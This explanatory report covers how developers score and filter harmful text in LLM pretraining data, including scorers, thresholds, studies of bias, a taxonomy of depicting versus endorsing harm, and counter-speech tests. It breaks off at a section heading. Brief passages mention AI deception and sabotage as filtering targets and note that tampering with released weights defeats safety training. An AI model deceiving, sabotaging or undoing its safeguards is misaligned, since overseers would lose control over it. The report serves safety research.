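# Depiction, discussion and endorsement of harm in the scoring of training documents

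## What document harm scorers are and how they are used

A large language model learns to write by predicting text. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a developer runs trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through the model and adjusts it to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Most of that text comes from the web. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes starting with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Simple rules on length, repetition, spam and language cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. That is too many for people to read, so developers use programs to decide which to keep.

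Some of those pages contain racist propaganda, fraud scripts or advice on hurting people, and a model trained on them learns to continue them. Developers can train the finished model to refuse harmful requests, but that later training is fragile. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter model complied with few harmful requests after standard pretraining and safety training, but with 38.8% of them after a little further training on school mathematics. The paper concludes that developers should deal with harmful text before the model has learned from it. Legal caution is another motive. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open Swiss model, lists toxicity filtering under data compliance, next to privacy and website owners' wishes.

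A document harm scorer is any rule or model that gives a text a harm label or score so that a developer can sort a training corpus by it.

### What follows a high score

Developers often remove documents whose harm score exceeds a threshold, which they set in different ways. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) and *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) removed every document with a toxicity score above 3 from their Portuguese and Hindi corpora, respectively, and kept them as a separate subset for research. In the Hindi corpus, these were 498,892 of 83,580,399 documents, about 0.6%. The Apertus developers instead removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language. A percentile threshold fixes the share of text removed, regardless of how much is harmful. If 1% of the documents in a language are harmful, at least four in five of the removed documents are harmless.

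Masking works on smaller stretches. The document stays in the corpus, but the developer leaves chosen tokens out of the training loss, the quantity that training drives down. With a mask $G$ that is 1 for an ordinary token and 0 for a masked one, the loss over a text of $N$ tokens is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i=1}^{N} G_i \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $|G|$ is the number of tokens that still count. The model has the masked words as context when it predicts what follows them, but training no longer pushes it to produce them. The Apertus developers use this formula with a mask over 2% of tokens, chosen without regard to harm, to keep the model from memorising its sources. To mask for harm, a developer sets $G_i$ to 0 wherever a scorer has flagged the token.

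Maini and colleagues combined tagging with rewriting. To tag the data, they inserted a special marker token at random positions in every passage that scored as unsafe, amounting to 5% of its length, and never in safe text, so the model learns to associate the marker with unsafe text. During generation, the decoding program computes how probable the marker would be as the next token after each candidate continuation, and discards the half of the candidates with the highest probabilities.

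Rewriting, or recontextualisation, keeps a document's information and changes its framing. Maini and colleagues gave documents with middling scores to a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, with instructions to explain the harm and add context. In one of their examples, a photo archive's page on a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The archive page records the crime without praising it, and the opening of the new version leaves out the town, the year and the number of victims. Maini and colleagues turned the documents with the highest scores into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then into moral lessons.

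### Four kinds of scorer

The simplest scorer is a blocklist, a list of words whose presence causes a document to be removed or flagged. The best-known list comes from the picture agency Shutterstock and consists mainly of sexual vocabulary. Google's developers applied it to C4, a web corpus from 2019, and *From Data to Device* (2026), the report on a small German model, still cites it as a familiar filtering strategy. One listed word is enough, whatever the page is about, so the filter removes sex educators' pages along with pornographers', as Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) note in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. A URL blocklist checks only a page's address, not its text.

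Other scorers are classifiers trained on short online comments that people had rated for toxicity. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, released the comment collection behind many of them and runs Perspective API, an online service that returns the probability that readers would find a comment toxic. (The service closes on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.) The makers of Dolma, the corpus behind the first Olmo models, used Jigsaw's comments to train a classifier with FastText, a lightweight tool that averages numerical representations of words and short word sequences, so word order beyond those sequences hardly matters. In a two-line comment, a slur is usually an insult to somebody. A web page may run to ten thousand words and contain quotations, footnotes and several speakers, and a classifier trained on comments has had little chance to learn how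 these affect the meaning of a slur.

Developers can also train classifiers on web pages. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) built one called HarmFormer, along with labels that separate pages about a harm from pages that promote it. Maini and colleagues trained theirs on 10,000 examples that a GPT-4 model had labelled. These classifiers can take into account the words around a passage, but developers have to split pages that are longer than the input window.

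The most expensive scorer is a general language model with a rubric, a written scale defining each score. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score web pages from 0 to 5 with a brief justification for each score, then used the same prompt with a smaller open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, for most of the scoring. To save money, developers may send only the doubtful cases to a language model. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for the much smaller datasets used in post-training, first runs a comment classifier that rates each text on six dimensions of toxicity. With the settings in its example, the toolkit keeps texts whose highest rating is below 0.1, removes those above 0.5, and can have a language model judge those in between. Its documentation recommends raising the lower threshold to 0.2 for clinical, legal or social-science text, because sensitive subjects raise the ratings of harmless text into the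 doubtful range.

### Thresholds and errors

Suppose that 50 pages in a sample of 1,000 are harmful, and that a scorer with a certain threshold flags 120.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful pages | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless pages | 80 | 870 | 950 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

The 80 harmless pages that the scorer flagged are false positives, and the 10 harmful pages that it passed are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged pages that are harmful, here 40 of 120, or a third. Recall is the share of harmful pages that the scorer flagged, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The scorer in the table passes 92% of harmless pages, but two thirds of the pages it flags are harmless because harmless pages are so much more common. On a pool like Olmo 3's, a scorer that wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless pages would flag nearly 100 million of them.

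A lower threshold can only increase recall and the number of false positives. Maini and colleagues openly accepted more false positives in order to miss as little unsafe text as possible, scoring each document with both their classifier and a language model and keeping the higher score. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how the developer handles flagged pages, since a false positive matters more if the developer deletes the page than if the developer tags it. It also depends on who sorted the pages into the two rows of the table and which definition of harm they used.

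### What developers use, and how far the scorers disagree

For a paper at the AAAI conference, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, went through 55 technical reports on English language models and looked for any method of keeping harmful text out. They found eight:

- taking text only from trusted sources such as Wikipedia and books;
- collecting pages that people have vouched for, for instance links with at least three upvotes on Reddit;
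- keeping pages that resemble a high-quality sample;
- toxicity classifiers;
- word lists and other rules;
- URL blocklists;
- human selection or evaluation;
- an in-house safety policy that the report does not spell out.

Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of a filtering strategy for a further group of models, which includes GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. They see a growing disengagement from the problem. The reports did become vaguer, but a report that does not mention filtering is weak evidence that the developer did none. The newest reports in Stranisci and Hardmeier's list date from 2024, which may be why language models with rubrics are not listed as a separate strategy.

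They then tested seven filters from three of these families. They drew five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from an August 2024 Common Crawl snapshot, found the names of people, and linked them to a database that records the gender and origin of 10.8 million people. An average sample held 128,025 mentions, two thirds of them of Western men. They use "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. The table gives the share of mentions that each filter removed.

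| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3% |
| HateBase word list (slurs) | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
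| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier stress that all five filters that look for harm affect women most, but the evidence is stronger for some filters than for others. For Perspective API, the gap is four or five mentions per sample. FastText and profanity-check remove Western women at three to four times the rate of Western men, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The occupations suggest a cause. Among the Western women whom the harm filters removed, the most frequent occupation was pornographic actor, which is not among the five most frequent in the unfiltered sample. The two similarity filters remove more men than women, but they detect harm poorly. The Wikipedia version discarded 15% of sentences but kept about nine tenths of those that the other filters had flagged (the paper gives 90.5% in one place and 93.5% in another).

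The scorers also disagree about which sentences are harmful. Perspective API flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and FastText 2,649. Of the sentences that FastText flagged, profanity-check flagged only 35.8%. The word lists also tend to match different terms. "Sex" and "nude" are among the most frequent matches for Shutterstock's list, while "slave" and "married to" are among the most frequent for HateBase's. In a sample of sentences about named people, "slave" and "married to" are unlikely to indicate hatred. The filters cannot all be right, but the experiment doesn't show which are, because nobody labelled the sentences by hand.

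In the follow-up by Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, two linguistics students read 500 sentences that mention gender or regional origin and said whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of what four pretraining filters had flagged. This figure does not estimate the filters' precision on the web at large, because the sample deliberately favoured sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. The students also did not always agree with each other (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.46). Still, the result makes it hard to treat a flag from such a filter as a finding of harm. The study's larger sample also shows how much flagging depends on vocabulary. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the Shutterstock list matched 76.8% of those about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people. HateBase matched a larger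 share of the sentences about cisgender people, because its slurs do not include words for transgender people.

Open projects from 2025 and 2026 have not converged on a method. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a corpus of openly licensed text and applies standard filters for language, length, toxicity and personal data to its plain text. The Apertus, Portuguese and Hindi projects all score for toxicity. For Olmo 3's web text, the developers describe a URL blocklist for spam and adult sites, a classifier that sorts pages into 24 topics, and another for quality, but no toxicity classifier, though Dolma came with one. They then chose how much of each topic to train on by testing many mixtures on small models, and the best mixture strongly favoured science and software. Pages about massacres can therefore become rarer in the training data even if no scorer rated them harmful.

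### One sentence in seven texts

Take the sentence "They should be driven out of the village", where "they" are some families who settled there a few years ago. It stands in seven documents:

1. a pamphlet that calls on the villagers to do it;
2. a news report that quotes the pamphlet after somebody has set fire to a house;
3. the court judgment against the pamphlet's author, which cites the sentence as evidence of incitement;
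4. a rebuttal by a neighbour, who repeats the sentence in order to answer it;
5. a historian's edition of sources, which reprints the pamphlet in full with a short note on its origin;
6. a novel in which a character says it at a meeting;
7. the testimony of a survivor, who remembers hearing it through a window.

An eighth document is a friendly letter to all households that does not contain the sentence. The writer recalls how quiet the village used to be, suggests that nobody sell the families bread or firewood, and looks forward to having the lane "to ourselves" again by spring.

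The sentence contains no slurs or obscenities, so a blocklist has nothing to match in any of the seven documents unless the judge or the survivor also repeats the insults that went with it. A classifier that scores one sentence at a time gives it the same score in all seven. A scorer that processes the whole page has more to go on, but it must also handle a pamphlet and a historian's reprint that differ by one short note, and a letter in which every word is polite. Its designers still have to decide which of the eight documents it should flag.

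## Depicting, discussing, endorsing and instructing

The eight documents about the village all concern the same harm, the expulsion of some families, but their authors do different things with it. The pamphleteer demands it, the novelist shows a character demanding it, and the judge explains why the demand was a crime. A developer who wants to treat these documents differently needs definitions precise enough that two people labelling the same page will usually agree.

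### Six relations between a text and a harm

A text *depicts* a harm if it represents a harmful act, event or speaker, real or fictional. It *discusses* a harm if it treats the harm as a subject, by explaining, reporting, studying or opposing it. It *endorses* a harm if it presents the harm as good, deserved or permissible. It *incites* a harm if it calls on its audience to carry it out. It *instructs* if it gives details that help someone carry out the harm, whatever the author thinks of it. A text can also *commit* a harm, as when the writer uses it to threaten or insult a person.

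Each row below has a test sentence, which must be true of a text for the label to apply, and two short texts that differ only in that relation.

| Relation | Test sentence | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depiction | Somebody in the text does, suffers or calls for the harm. | The family left the village in March. | The family left the village in March, after three men had set fire to their house. |
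| Discussion | The text informs or argues about the harm, beyond showing it. | Three men set fire to the house. | Three men set fire to the house. It was the fourth arson attack in the district since the pamphlet appeared. |
| Endorsement | The author presents the harm as good, deserved or permissible. | Three men set fire to the house. | Three men set fire to the house, and the family had it coming. |
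| Incitement | The author calls on readers to do the harm. | Whoever burned that house did the village a service. | Whoever burned that house did the village a service, and now it is your turn. |
| Instruction | Somebody who wanted to do the harm would find it easier or safer after reading the text. | Somebody cut off the family's water. | Somebody cut off the family's water at the unlocked valve behind the chapel. |
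| Commission | Sending the text to its target is itself a harm. | To the family at number 9: a house burned down last night, so please test your smoke alarm. | To the family at number 9: a house burned down last night, and yours is next. |

The labels can overlap. The pamphlet both endorses and incites the expulsion. The neighbour's rebuttal discusses the expulsion and repeats the pamphlet's words only to answer them, which philosophers call mentioning words rather than using them. The tests for endorsement and incitement apply to the author because a novel or a court judgment can include a speaker who endorses the harm when its author does not. A sentence such as "Three men set fire to the house" could come from a novel or a newspaper, and readers can tell which only from its framing, the words around it.

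Incitement and threats are acts performed with words, so the definitions of incitement and commission use a distinction from the philosophy of language. In lectures published in 1962, J. L. Austin separated the locutionary act of saying something from the illocutionary act performed in saying it, such as asserting or threatening, and the perlocutionary act of having an effect by saying it, such as persuading or frightening somebody. The definitions concern illocutionary acts, so a pamphlet incites even if every villager ignores it. This suits a document harm scorer, which has the text but no record of what readers did next.

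John Searle objected that Austin's locutionary acts collapse into his illocutionary acts. Reiland explains in *Austin vs. Searle on locutionary and illocutionary acts* that Austin meant locutionary acts to carry force, meaning that the speaker puts the content forward in some way and does not merely express it, but had defined all force as illocutionary. The six definitions hold whoever is right, because they need only the distinction between content and force, which is covered in a section of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*. The same content, three men burning a house, can be put forward as a report, a boast, an appeal or a threat.

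Whether a text instructs depends only on its content, so instruction does not fit this scheme. The location of a valve helps a vandal equally whether the author reports the sabotage, regrets it or recommends it.

### Stance and instruction are independent

A text's stance is the attitude it expresses toward the harm it contains: for, against or neutral. A developer can infer little from the stance about whether the text gives instructions. A page that condemns a poisoner but prints his recipe, doses included, is still hazardous, while a text that praises violence may describe no method at all. A neutral toxicology textbook can be more useful to a poisoner than either.

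Lawyers have met this problem in arguments over free speech. In *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh begins his examples of speech that makes crimes easier with textbooks and magazines, which are not propaganda for crime. An announcement of his talk at Stanford CIS (2004), Stanford Law School's internet centre, gives his definition of such speech as any communication that, "intentionally or not", conveys information that makes it easier or safer for some of its audience to commit crimes, torts, acts of war or suicide, or to get away with them. This report's definition of instruction follows his in not requiring intention.

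Some laws against instruction make the teacher's intention or knowledge part of the offense. Volokh's blog post *Attorney General Nominee Eric Holder, the First Amendment, and Crime-Facilitating Speech* quotes a clause of a US statute that forbids teaching someone to make explosives while knowing that this person intends to use the lesson for a federal crime of violence. A court can investigate what the teacher knew, but a scorer has only the page, which anyone might read, so it has to judge instruction by the details there.

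Existing labels blur the distinction between harmful intent and harmful instruction. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, the toxic label is for harmful intent, but its examples include detailed fraud guides and instructions for substance abuse as well as hate propaganda. One example of toxic text about self-inflicted harm is a page on how to vomit quickly and quietly, on a site whose address suggests advice about soundproofing. Its author may have been concerned only with noise. If the label is right, it is because a reader with an eating disorder could use the page to do harm, which is a judgment about instruction. A recipe for poison that also condemns poisoning would be topical by its intent but toxic by its details.

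The confusion also affects what developers do after scoring. Maini and colleagues rewrite unsafe web text to keep its information but make its framing critical. This can turn text that praises violence into something harmless, but it doesn't help with the recipe unless the rewriter also removes the doses, which are part of the information the method is meant to keep.

A developer may deliberately filter by topic when the knowledge could help someone cause mass casualties. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to bioweapons. Their stricter setting removed every training document that contained at least two of these terms, or 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. This filter would remove both a biosecurity expert's warning and an enthusiast's notes. Removing the warning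 would not be a false positive, because the designers wanted the model not to know the subject. The filter can still make errors by that standard, such as removing a page about farming that happens to mention pathogens.

### The argument for removing only endorsement

Much of the criticism of harm filters assumes that they ought to remove propaganda and keep everything else on the same subjects. As an explicit argument, it has four premises:

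1. The filter exists to stop a model from favouring or producing harm.
2. A model learns a document's stance along with its content.
3. Scorers can detect stance across a whole corpus.
4. What the kept text teaches outweighs the remaining risk.

Therefore developers should remove documents that endorse a harm and keep those that only depict or discuss it. *Towards Safer Pretraining* similarly recommends filtering out toxic pages and keeping topical ones, but its toxic label also covers instruction. A filter that removed only endorsement would keep a document that condemns a poisoner but includes the poisoner's recipe.

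The first premise is ambiguous about what counts as "producing harm". A model can produce harm by writing propaganda, but also by answering a poisoner's question correctly, without favouring anything. O'Brien and colleagues draw a similar line between propensities, such as toxicity or a readiness to comply with harmful requests, and knowledge, meaning precise facts that a model learns from a small subset of its training documents. If a developer wants the model to lack certain knowledge, a document's stance doesn't matter. The filter's purpose is partly a choice that no experiment can settle, but that choice depends on the factual question of whether developers can keep a model from passing on what it has learned. Attacks on safety-trained models would help answer that question, provided that the attackers include people who can retrain the model as well as people who can only prompt it.

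The second premise looks doubtful given how training works. A model trained on "They should be driven out of the village" learns to predict the same words in both the pamphlet and the court judgment. The judge's disapproval can affect what the model learns from the sentence only through the surrounding words. If the model gave those words little weight, it would learn the pamphleteer's claim from both documents, and removing one pamphlet while keeping ten judgments that quote it would achieve very little. The premise could also fail in the other direction, because a model might learn from the pamphlet how pamphleteers write, as a historian does, without becoming more inclined to agree with them.

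To decide between these possibilities, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models on corpora with the same harmful claims, differing only in whether the surrounding text supports or rejects them. They would then compare what the models assert when not asked to role-play. One version of this test is to train on false statements labeled as false.

A critic can object to the third premise that a document's wording often gives little sign of its stance, as in the historian's edition and the friendly letter. A news report about hatred may consist largely of hateful quotations. A scorer that handled ordinary pages well could still fail on pages like these, where the topic doesn't reveal the stance. The relevant evidence would be a scorer's precision and recall on real web pages that people have read in full, including enough pairs of pages on the same subject with opposite stances.

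Invented test documents are a poor substitute for real ones. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested several classifiers for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons on documents that language models had written. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written rules performed best. They then added a classifier of this kind as a second step in filtering a real corpus. The filter was meant to reduce the model's knowledge of such weapons, but the resulting model did slightly better on questions about them than a model trained without any filter. The researchers suspect that the invented documents were too unlike real ones. There is little reason to think that invented documents would work better for testing classifiers of stance.

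The fourth premise requires comparing unlike things. The benefits of keeping discussion are spread over millions of ordinary conversations, whereas the remaining risk may lie in a few pages that matter a great deal. How much a missed page matters also depends on what the developer is trying to prevent. One missed pamphlet among thousands probably changes a model's attitudes very little, but one missed protocol might be enough to teach it a dangerous skill. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, raise the possibility that sufficiently capable models could learn such skills from a few samples that slip through.

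The premise may therefore hold for lynching postcards and fail for pathogen engineering, so developers would need separate evidence for each subject. They could train models with and without the discussion, then test their general knowledge, their ability to recognise and answer harmful claims, and their tendency to produce them. Standard benchmarks would not be enough, because removing so much text may change a model in ways they do not cover, as O'Brien and colleagues warn about their own filter. People who know how attackers work would have to estimate the remaining risk, since benchmarks can measure what a model knows but not what anyone would do with it.

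### The case for removing a whole topic

Researchers who remove a topic from training data do so because of what can happen after a model's release. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, nobody can recall the copies. O'Brien and colleagues note that outsiders can alter these copies in any way, and report that earlier safeguards against such tampering failed within several hundred steps of further training. They therefore want the model never to learn about the topic. They accept filtering out too much in order to miss as little as possible, and they expect better classifiers to reduce the excess.

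Rathi and Radford make a related case, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous field. They argue that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it, and that new attacks keep defeating safeguards added later. They concede that filtering is "a blunt instrument" and hard to get right for information with both good and bad uses, where developers care about what users can get out of the model. They still consider it the safer option as long as there are no robust alternatives. To reduce the drawbacks, they propose giving the public the filtered model and giving trusted users a version that the developer has trained further on the missing material.

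Volokh's legal proposal has a similar structure. He would generally protect speech that makes crime easier, except for information that creates "extraordinarily serious harms" and speech that "seems to have virtually no noncriminal uses". The quoted wording is from Steven Gey's summary, which Volokh quotes on his blog. Gey adds that the protection depends on how narrowly courts read these exceptions. Developers who filter by topic have the same difficulty in deciding where a topic ends.

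*ConceptGuard* (2026), a benchmark for removing knowledge from trained models, used GPT-5 to pick out concepts from harmful prompts that could plausibly occur in both benign and harmful contexts. It excluded concepts for which merely seeking information might indicate a harmful aim. Two graduate students then checked about 1,000 of the results and agreed well (Cohen's kappa 0.81). But they were reviewing suggestions from a model whose instructions had been refined over several rounds, so their agreement is weak evidence of how people would sort raw web pages.

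O'Brien and colleagues' distinction suggests filtering dangerous knowledge by topic and everything else by stance, though they say that filtering appears insufficient to suppress propensities such as writing toxic text. Some researchers also remove topics to change what a model is inclined to do. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests whether text about AI systems makes models behave worse, and its keyword filter flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data to catch most mentions of AI, favourable or not. The experiment needed a corpus nearly free of the subject, but the paper calls the method probably unsuitable for production models. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out both research papers that describe effective ways for an AI to deceive or sabotage and documents that encourage it, in the hope of making models less capable of such behaviour and less inclined to it. If a critical paper can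 teach a model the inclination it criticises, filtering by stance is not enough for that subject, because it would keep the critical papers.

Filtering by topic can also enable political censorship. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that the methods developers use to make models safe are equally suited to censorship, and they cite reports that Chinese companies filter training data with lists of politically forbidden keywords. A model cannot reproduce information that was absent from pretraining unless somebody supplies it later, so a user may never notice the gap. Ball and Hackemann want safety research to continue, but they want researchers to plan for its misuse.

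Their objection also applies to filtering by stance. They observe that keyword filters are good at removing particular facts or events, whereas filters that use a trained model can remove viewpoints. A scorer that could reliably tell endorsement from discussion would be a viewpoint filter. A government that considered a separatist movement harmful could use it to delete the movement's own writings and keep every official account of them.

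## Using harmful words and mentioning them in counter-speech

The neighbour who answers the pamphlet in the village has to repeat its claim, because readers can't follow a rebuttal without knowing what it rebuts. She mentions the pamphlet's words in order to oppose them, while the pamphleteer uses them to make the claim. Researchers call writing like hers counter-speech, meaning speech that answers and opposes hateful or false speech. Her page opposes the expulsion more directly than any other, yet it shares more wording with the pamphlet than a page that avoids the subject.

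### What counts as a mention

"Bread contains flour" uses the word "bread" to talk about food, whereas "'Bread' has five letters" mentions it. Logicians needed this distinction to avoid confusing expressions with the things they stand for. In his work on truth from the early 1930s, Alfred Tarski needed names for sentences to say when they are true, and he could form a sentence's name by putting it in quotation marks. "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white" mentions the sentence on the left and uses it on the right. W. V. O. Quine made the same convention a rule of careful writing in *Mathematical Logic* (1940).

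Ordinary writers don't follow Quine's rule, so a program can't find mentions just by looking for quotation marks. Paul Saka argued in a 1998 article that mentioning depends on what the speaker wants the audience to attend to, so a speaker can mention a word without marking it. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson had already extended the idea of mentioning from words to thoughts in 1981. On their account of irony, a speaker echoes a thought that somebody else holds or might hold, and shows an attitude toward it. A villager who looks at the burnt house and says "Well, at least we're safe now" echoes the pamphleteer to mock him, without using quotation marks or a verb such as "said".

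In 2010, the computational linguist Shomir Wilson proposed a definition for text analysis in which tokens in a sentence are a mention if they refer to one of their own properties, which may be their spelling, their meaning or who said them. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applies this definition to replies to harmful posts, where two kinds of mention matter most. A writer can attribute words to somebody else ("the claim that they steal is a lie") or comment on the words themselves ("'invasion' is an odd name for four families").

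Mentioning a claim does not rule out being committed to its truth, since people can quote a claim because they agree with it. They can also use words without asserting anything.

| | Writer accepts the claim | Writer does not commit to it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | They are thieves. | Are they thieves? |
| Mention | "They are thieves," my grandfather used to say, and he was right. | "They are thieves," says the pamphlet. |

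A scorer that detected mentions perfectly would still pass the grandfather's sentence, which endorses the claim. It might also flag the question, which could be an insinuation or an honest inquiry. Gligorić and colleagues note that harmful language often takes the form of questions and other statements that don't commit the writer to anything. The use-mention distinction can therefore help a scorer identify a text's stance, but it isn't enough to determine it.

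Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore argued in *Slurring Words* (2013) that slurs are prohibited words, and that people who care about the prohibition can take offense even when a writer only quotes one. If they are right, a linguist's article that quotes a slur to condemn it may still offend readers. A developer who wants the model never to write the word could mask its tokens and keep the rest of the article.

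Members of a targeted group also use slurs among themselves to express pride or affection, which linguists call reclaiming. These speakers use the word rather than mention it, but they mean no contempt, so a text can be harmless without being a mention. Conversely, a website can print the whole pamphlet in quotation marks "for discussion" without discussing it. Every sentence is then a mention by Wilson's definition, but the site spreads the pamphlet as effectively as its author did. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that writers can use mention to hide what they mean.

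### Denunciations in HateCheck

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a set of short English test cases, to find out which kinds of text confuse hate speech classifiers. They first interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that work on online hate. Several worried about counter-speech, and one described people who quote a hateful post to call out its author and get flagged too. The set has 3,728 cases in 29 tests, and each case has one correct label. Most cases come from templates with a slot for one of seven groups, such as women, Muslims or immigrants. Five trained annotators checked each case and agreed almost perfectly (Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several people, was 0.93).

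Two tests concern counter-speech. One has 173 denunciations that quote hate, such as "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful." The other has 141 that refer to hate without quoting it, such as "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting." Röttger and colleagues ran four classifiers on the set. Two were versions of BERT, a language model from Google, that they had trained on different collections of labelled tweets. The other two, Jigsaw's Perspective API and Two Hat's SiftNinja, were commercial. For Perspective, they used the "identity attack" score with a cutoff of 50%. The table gives the percentage of cases that each classifier labelled correctly in some of the tests.

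| Test | BERT, first collection | BERT, second collection | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dehumanising statements (hateful) | 91.4 | 80.7 | 98.6 | 10.0 |
| Denunciations that quote hate | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Denunciations that refer to hate | 29.1 | 29.8 | 18.4 | 79.4 |
| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Neutral statements that name a group | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
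| Harmless profanity | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |

Perspective flagged nearly every dehumanising statement, but also more than four in five denunciations that quote one. SiftNinja scored high on harmless text because it labelled almost everything harmless, and it caught only 9% of the hateful cases overall. The profanity row suggests that Perspective and the BERT models did more than match bad words. They could tell harmless swearing from hate, but often mislabelled denunciations that quote hateful statements.

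These figures don't predict how often a scorer would flag a web page that quotes hate. The average test case has about nine words, so the quotation makes up much of the text, while a web page usually has more room to make its stance clear. Röttger and colleagues also warn that passing a test shows only the absence of one weakness. But the tests do show that classifiers from 2020 and 2021 could fail when the text explicitly opposed the quotation within a few words of it. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) describes a successor suite of 36,582 cases written by native speakers in ten languages.

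### Replies that people actually wrote

Gligorić and colleagues tested scorers on less tidy material, a collection of 1,826 pairs, each made up of a harmful statement and a reply to it. Human experts wrote the replies to the hateful statements. The false claims were about COVID-19 vaccines and came from social media, and other users or people recruited by researchers wrote the replies to them. The longest run of words that a reply shared with its statement averaged 3.44 words. In one pair, the statement is a complaint that children are "being forced fed" Islam in schools. The person replying asks "What do you mean by being forced fed?" and adds that they have seen nothing of the kind. The borrowed words are not in quotation marks, and only the question shows where they came from.

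Two annotators checked 160 statements and replies from these pairs and found that all the harmful statements in the sample used the shared words and all the replies mentioned them. The researchers then set two tasks. In the first, they gave three OpenAI models definitions of use and mention and asked them to label each text as one or the other. GPT-4, the best overall, labelled 20.0% of the replies to hate and 23.4% of the replies to misinformation as uses. GPT-3.5 Turbo made this mistake less often (6.8% and 8.1%), but it also labelled half of the actual misinformation as mention.

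The second task was to say whether the text was hateful or, for the other pairs, misinformation, which is what a moderator or a developer with a document harm scorer cares about. For this task, the researchers also tested some widely used classifiers. The table gives the results for hate.

| Scorer | Replies flagged as hateful | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 25.6% | 13.3% |
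| ToxiGen HateBERT | 24.4% | 77.8% |
| Perspective, identity attack | 21.1% | 33.3% |
| Perspective, toxicity | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| RoBERTa hate speech classifier | 17.8% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |
| Perspective, insult | 4.4% | 61.1% |

All these percentages are multiples of one ninetieth, so they appear to come from 90 replies and 90 statements. GPT-4's 8.9% would then be eight replies and Perspective's 20.0% eighteen. The paper's margins of error for the two overlap slightly. The misinformation figures are more precise. GPT-4 flagged 10.2% of those replies as misinformation, the two GPT-3.5 models more than 20%, and a RoBERTa classifier for fake news 97.9%.

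Gligorić and colleagues tested whether confusing use with mention causes these false positives by comparing GPT-4's results on the two tasks for each reply. GPT-4 flagged 15.8% of replies as hateful or false where it had mistaken a mention for a use, compared with 4.5% where it had recognised the mention. The researchers conclude that the first error leads to the second. The comparison can't quite show this, because subtle wording in a reply could cause both errors. The pattern is also much clearer for misinformation than for hate, where the rates were 12.5% and 6.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37).

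A better test is to change how the model handles mentions and see whether false positives fall. The researchers tried three additions to GPT-4's prompt: a few examples of hateful statements and replies to them, an instruction about mention, and both together with a request to reason step by step. All three reduced the errors, and the combination reduced them most. With the combination, GPT-4 flagged 1.6% of replies to hate, down from 8.9%, and 4.2% of replies to misinformation, down from 10.2%. It still recognised 77.6% of hateful statements, down from 80.0%, and 89.6% of misinformation, down from 92.0%. GPT-3.5 Turbo also made fewer false positives, but its recognition of misinformation fell by more than a quarter.

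The remedy works on these replies, but it may not work by teaching models the difference between use and mention. The added instruction says that if a text only mentions hateful language, "the text is not hateful when debunking", which is a condition about stance. Every reply in the data opposes the statement it answers, so a model that checked only for disapproval would do as well as one that distinguished use from mention. Testing on approving quotations, like the grandfather's remark, would show which of the two a model was doing.

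### Why scorers flag counter-speech

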